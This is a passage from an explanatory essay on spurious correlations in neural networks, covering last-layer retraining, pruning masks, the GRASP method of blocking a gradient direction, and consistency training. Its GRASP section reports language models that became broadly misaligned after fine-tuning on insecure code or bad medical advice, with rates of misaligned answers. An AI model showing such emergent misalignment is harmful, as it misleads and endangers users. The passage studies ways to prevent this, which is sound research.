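A new last layer can fail even if the network represents the core feature, because it can use only information that a linear classifier can read. The test also needs balanced data, so someone has to know the shortcut in advance. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) re-examines the method on an image network and emphasises worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst. Average accuracy can hide a failure. If 95% of the test pairs fit the shortcut, a model that gets all of those right and all the others wrong has 95% average accuracy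 and zero worst-group accuracy.

### Masks and compressed models

If a network contains both the shortcut and the core feature, removing the right parts might leave only the core feature. Meissner and colleagues (2022) trained masks that reduced a model's reliance on shortcuts without changing any of its weights. This seems to contradict Du and colleagues' finding that compressed models, which also have parts removed, rely on shortcuts more than the originals do.

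They are compatible because the two procedures keep different parts. Suppose one part of a network carries the shortcut, which is right on 95% of examples, and four other parts together carry the core feature. Compression is meant to preserve ordinary accuracy with as few parts as possible, so it keeps the first part and discards the other four. A mask trained to do well where the shortcut fails keeps those four and discards the first.

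Earlier experiments make the uneven sizes in this example plausible. In Lai and colleagues' reading tests, BERT needed four times as many of the numbers in its last layer for questions without a shortcut as for questions with one. Compression can also damage a model's handling of the exceptions with little effect on its ordinary accuracy. Getting all of Tu and colleagues' 727 exceptions in MNLI wrong would lower a model's accuracy on the training set by only 0.2 percentage points. Prasanna and colleagues stopped pruning when BERT fell below 90% of its original performance, a limit that would allow a much larger drop.

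Redundancy measured on ordinary test data can therefore be misleading. Some parts that seem dispensable for MNLI may handle the cases where the shortcut fails. Testing each pruned model on HANS as well would show how many do.

Success from training a mask is weaker evidence that the original model already contained the skill than success from training only the last layer, because training a mask can itself create the skill. The result still shows that selecting the right frozen weights is enough to produce a less biased model.

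### Blocking a direction without naming the shortcut

The methods so far depend on some prior idea of the shortcut, although a very small BERT can stand in for a list of features. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for it in the weight changes instead. Their method, GRASP, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model as usual with low-rank additions.
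2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest single direction of change, described by an output vector u and an input vector v, each of length 1.
3. Discard the additions and train again from the start, removing that direction from every gradient g.

The removal replaces g with

g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

For a 2 × 2 gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and u and v both equal to (1, 0), the method changes the 3 to zero and leaves the other entries alone. It also leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. The aim is to stop fine-tuning from making the model rely more on the unwanted feature, without deleting the feature, which the model may need for legitimate purposes.

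The strongest direction could just as well correspond to the task as to the unwanted feature, so the researchers make three assumptions under which it corresponds to the feature. First, the feature pushes each weight matrix in the same direction on every example, and only the size of the push varies. Second, the task is complex, so its average gradient is spread fairly evenly over many directions. Third, the pretrained model does not already associate the feature with the task, so learning that association produces a much larger gradient than learning the task.

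With a large training set, they prove that the match between the direction found and the true one is at least about

1 − 2T / (S√r)

where S and T are the sizes of the unwanted feature's and the task's average gradients, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If S is five times T and r is 16, the match is at least 0.9 out of 1. If S equals T and r is 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

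The researchers tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write insecure code, and on 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on either bad medical advice or mostly right-leaning financial posts from Reddit. Training on insecure code or bad medical advice can produce emergent misalignment. Training on the financial posts shifted the model's answers on unrelated political topics.

| Measure | Pretrained | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
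|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code: misaligned answers elsewhere | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code: flawed programs (the task) | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical: misaligned answers elsewhere | – | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Medical: adherence to the trained style, 0 to 5 | – | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Reddit: political lean, 0 (left) to 1 (right) | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| Reddit: quality of financial content, 0 to 5 | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

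(The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers.)

The strongest result is for insecure code, where misalignment was still zero after three passes through the data with GRASP. For comparison, the researchers blocked a direction found with labelled examples of misaligned answers. This cut misalignment to 0.6% after one pass, but it rose to 3.3% after two, apparently because training had produced the same behaviour through other directions.

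GRASP was less successful in the political test, where it removed about 55% of the drift in political lean but recovered only about a quarter of the quality that the financial answers had lost. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also chose datasets for which their assumptions were plausible. They recommend checking that one direction of change clearly stands out from the rest, and inspecting it before deciding to block it.

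Word overlap in MNLI would be a harder case. A malicious or partisan tone runs through most or all of the training examples, whereas overlap pushes the model towards "entailment" on some pairs and is contradicted by others. MNLI may also be too simple a task. Choosing among three labels requires only two independent directions in the final scores, so the strongest change near the top of the network could easily be the task itself. None of the three tests involved a cue that predicts one label rather than another.

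### Training a model on its own answers

Africa and Mani (2026) tested such a cue in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, for example across several samples or differently worded prompts, and needs few or no human labels. The researchers wanted to know whether it would weaken or strengthen a model's existing faults.

One of the faults was a planted shortcut in restaurant reviews. The models, which had 7 to 70 billion parameters, rated each review's sentiment. In the training set, every positive review mentioned the restaurant's ambiance and no negative review did. The 4,279 test reviews reversed this pattern. After fine-tuning, the models followed the training pattern on an average of 40% of the test reviews.

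The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Reliance on the cue fell in 86 of 173 runs. Five of the methods trained the model on its own answers, and none of these changed the average by as much as four points in models of up to 20 billion parameters. This is unsurprising because a model that rates reviews by the word "ambiance" will generate labels that follow the same rule.

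The other two methods compare a prompt containing a misleading cue with a clean version. Training the model to give the same answer to both lowered reliance on the cue by an average of 13.2 points, while training it to have the same activations on both raised reliance by an average of 9.5 points. The first method lowered reliance in 14 of 20 runs and the second raised it in 14 of 20, results that could easily happen by chance.

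At 70 billion parameters, by contrast, reliance on the cue fell in nine of ten runs, by an average of 25.5 points. But these runs came from only two models, each fine-tuned on the reviews with a single seed and then given five kinds of consistency training. If those two models happened to learn the shortcut in an unstable form, all five methods could have appeared to work. Africa and Mani describe the results at this size as exploratory.
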